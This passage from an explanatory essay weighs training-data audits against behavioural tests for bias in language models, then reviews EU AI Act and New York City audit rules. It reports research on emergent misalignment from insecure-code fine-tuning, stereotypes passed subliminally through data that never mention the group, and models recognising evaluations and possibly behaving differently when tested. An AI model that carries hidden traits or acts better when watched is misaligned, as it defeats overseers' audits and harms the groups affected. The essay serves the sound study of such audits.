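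Flagging at random would catch 10% of the worst cases, so even a correlation of 0.5 is useful for deciding what to test first. But certifying that a model has no badly skewed categories would require a much higher correlation than researchers have found for stereotypes. The figures also somewhat overstate what an audit would catch, because they assume the correlation holds in the new model.

### Training data that looks harmless

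The calculation also assumes that the auditor has counted something related to the outcome. Sometimes the data that change how a model talks about a group don't mention the group.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, including one about gender roles. An auditor might have noticed the flaws in the code, but counting mentions of women and men would have found nothing relevant. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. An auditor who examined the code would therefore also have needed to judge what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

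The experiment shows that text about other subjects can affect a model's answers about a group, so an auditor who searches only text about that group, the natural place to look, can miss relevant material. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how the model treats women, and one question about gender roles can't show how large such an effect would be.

Close reading of the data also fails to reveal subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In the usual demonstration, as explained in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it write lists of random three-digit numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the numbers and ask for its favourite animal. If the trait has passed on, the copy is more likely to say "owl" than both the original model and a copy trained on numbers from a model with no such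 instruction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in the data as "invisible to human inspection". The effect isn't dependable, however. In *Subliminal Steering*, this basic method produced a meaningful change in only one of four models.

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether stereotypes about people can spread in the same way as a love of owls. They used deliberately biased models to write stories, computer code and solutions to maths problems, and removed any text that mentioned the group concerned, even indirectly. They then fine-tuned other models on what remained and asked them BBQ questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. The bias score, which has a maximum of 100, combines how strongly a model favours stereotyped answers with how often it fails to say that the answer is unknown.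 The table shows how much the score rose after training on the stories.

| Stereotype | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | +46.3 | +35.4 | +26.8 |
| Poor people are lazy | +21.9 | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| Black people are athletic | +16.6 | +14.5 | +8.9 |
| Men are better leaders | +16.0 | +20.6 | +22.3 |

These are the highest scores from several points in training, so they overstate the typical effect a little. The change was specific to the intended group. At one of those points, the Llama model's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7, while the average for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0. Code had a smaller effect, raising scores by 7.9 on average, and maths had practically none. The researchers suggest this is because there is too little freedom in how to write solutions to maths problems.

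The bias transferred more strongly when the biased model that wrote the stories belonged to the same family as the model trained on them. Training Mistral on stories from its own family raised its average score by 19.3 at the point the researchers compared, while stories from a Llama model raised it by only 6.6. For OLMo 2, stories from its own family raised the score by 13.5, and the Llama stories lowered it by 2.7. Data from an ordinary, unaltered model also lowered the scores slightly. The results show that a stereotype can pass through text that never mentions the group, but they don't show that this often happens by accident.

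Cho and colleagues also used fine-tuning to teach models the opposite of three stereotypes, such as the idea that poor people are diligent. Another model judged whether the Llama model's free-form answers were biased. The share of biased answers rose by 26 to 62 percentage points after training on the stereotypes, but changed by only 2 to 5 points after training on their opposites. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens associations more easily when the model has already learned them in pretraining. If so, an audit of only the fine-tuning data would miss the role of those earlier associations.

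An auditor can sometimes detect such data, but not by reading it. The researchers checked whether a model gave a dataset a higher probability when first shown the stereotype, compared with 20 neutral sentences of the same form. This test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of the six with the stereotype about men. The auditor needs to know which stereotype to look for and have a suitable model to run, so the test requires more than the data itself.

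### Tracing an answer back to its source

An auditor who can't reliably predict a model's answers by inspecting its training data could perhaps start with an answer and work backwards to the data. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. For each of 4,442 topics, such as butterflies or Disney films, they asked the model 30 times to choose one at random. On 1,590 topics, it gave the same answer at least 20 times.

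Olmo 3's fine-tuning data are public, so researchers could search more than two million examples for an explanation of the model's choices. A match had to contain the word "random", every key word of the question and a short reply with the model's answer, and the researchers checked each match by hand. One match explained why the fine-tuned model usually chose a tiger when asked for a big cat, although the base model most often chose a lion. It was a request for a random big cat with the reply "Tiger". Another match explained why the model favored the number 42.

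Such matches were rare, and most of the 1,590 answers had no single example that could explain them. Vo and colleagues think the causes are usually spread across many examples. Their search was also narrow. It wouldn't have counted an essay about tigers, for example, and it didn't cover the pretraining data, where some of the answers probably originated. Of the answers that best survived rewording of the question, 62% were also the base model's top answer.

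A training example that matches a model's answer is only a plausible explanation for that answer. To confirm that the example caused it, someone would have to remove the example, retrain the model and check whether the answer changed. Tracing the source of a model's treatment of a group would probably be harder, since what a model writes about women or Muslims can come from far more text than a preference for the number 42.

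### Secret data and data written by models

Searches like this are impossible for most widely used models because their developers keep the data secret. California now requires developers to publish some information about training data, but early disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic described their sources only broadly, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). An auditor can't use such descriptions to count how often a group appears in the data.

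Synthetic data limit what an audit can find, even when all the data are public. An auditor can count how often a synthetic text mentions women, but can't ask what share of it women wrote, because a model wrote it. The text may also carry preferences from that model. To trace them, the auditor would have to inspect the model's own training data, which may be secret or partly written by another model. Even for Olmo 3, public records don't let an auditor trace all such preferences to their source, because other companies' models wrote many of its fine-tuning answers.

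The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that hidden traits pass less easily between model families than within them. A company that trains each model on text from its predecessor may therefore have more reason to worry than the Olmo team. But visible content can pass a preference between any two models, as when GPT-4's judgements shaped the opinions of other chatbots.

### Gaps in behavioural tests

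Testing the finished model avoids these problems because it captures the effects of all the training data, including the parts nobody understands. But behavioural evaluations also have gaps.

The results depend on the wording of the prompt. Vo and colleagues also placed each of their questions in 30 everyday situations. Instead of asking for a random butterfly, for example, they asked which well-known butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. Across four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only about a quarter of the repeated answers stayed the same when the situation was added. The topics were trivial, so the same fraction may not apply to judgements about people. But company descriptions also changed the racial gaps in the hiring tests, so testing with a single prompt is clearly not enough.

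Testers also miss groups they don't think of, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Two genders, seven ethnic categories, five age bands and three dialects make 210 combinations. If a model accepts about half of all applicants, measuring the difference between two separate groups to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 decisions per group:

n = 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 · (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,800.

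Testing all 210 combinations would take about a million decisions. Using the same application for every group reduces the number considerably, and a language model can make a million short decisions fairly cheaply. Realistic test material is harder to get, because a tester needs authentic writing in each dialect, and hardly any is available for many small languages.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance. Tests of bias may be especially easy to recognise because researchers have published so many of them. If models behave better when they recognise a test, that could explain why Karvonen and Marks found larger racial gaps with more realistic prompts, but the added details could have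 changed the decisions for other reasons. Inspecting data has an advantage here, because a dataset doesn't change when someone examines it.

### What the law requires

European law relies partly on data audits. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many hiring and medical tools. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must also detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and its statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used.

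The law doesn't specify how representative the data must be. The formula from Rolf and colleagues often gives small groups a larger share of the dataset than they have of the patient population. A developer could therefore match its dataset to the population and still have a model that works badly for some patients. The Act's separate rules on risk management require developers to test high-risk systems as well as inspect the data.

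Technical standards might settle what counts as representative, but most are unfinished. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Partly because of these delays, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also makes it easier to label data by group. Article 10 had allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive information, such as race or health. A new Article 4a replaces that permission and extends it to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other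 AI.

They may use sensitive information only if it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. The new article does not require developers and users who gained the permission in 2026 to look for bias.

Developers of general-purpose models, which include most foundation models, must instead publish a summary of the content they used for training, from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mentions that the summary may help companies assess the diversity of the data and protect people from discrimination. But the template doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. For the amount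 of text, they tick one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would fit in the same box as a dataset several thousand times smaller.

In a summary of their training data, developers must describe the languages where applicable, but they don't have to give each language's share. They need to mention demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and feasible to describe. For synthetic data, they name the models that produced it if those are on the market. An auditor could use the summary to learn that a language is absent, but not to calculate any of the correlations that researchers have found.

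The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries, none from a major developer. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

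By the start of enforcement, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 training-data summaries and counted 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). They found the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral partly by accident. The lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries and reports that many are vague or incomplete. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

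New York City takes the opposite approach with hiring tools. Under its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has examined their results within the past year. The auditor doesn't need to see any training data. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often.

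If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates this ratio for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and the employer publishes the results. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which leaves employers some room to decide that theirs isn't covered.

An audit of outcomes can find a gap regardless of its cause, but it can miss two causes that cancel out. If a tool favoured distinctively Black names but penalized African American English, its overall ratio for Black applicants could be close to 1 even if those who use the dialect did much worse than the rest. The city's categories don't include dialect, so the published figures would not show this difference. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest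 groups can go unexamined here too.
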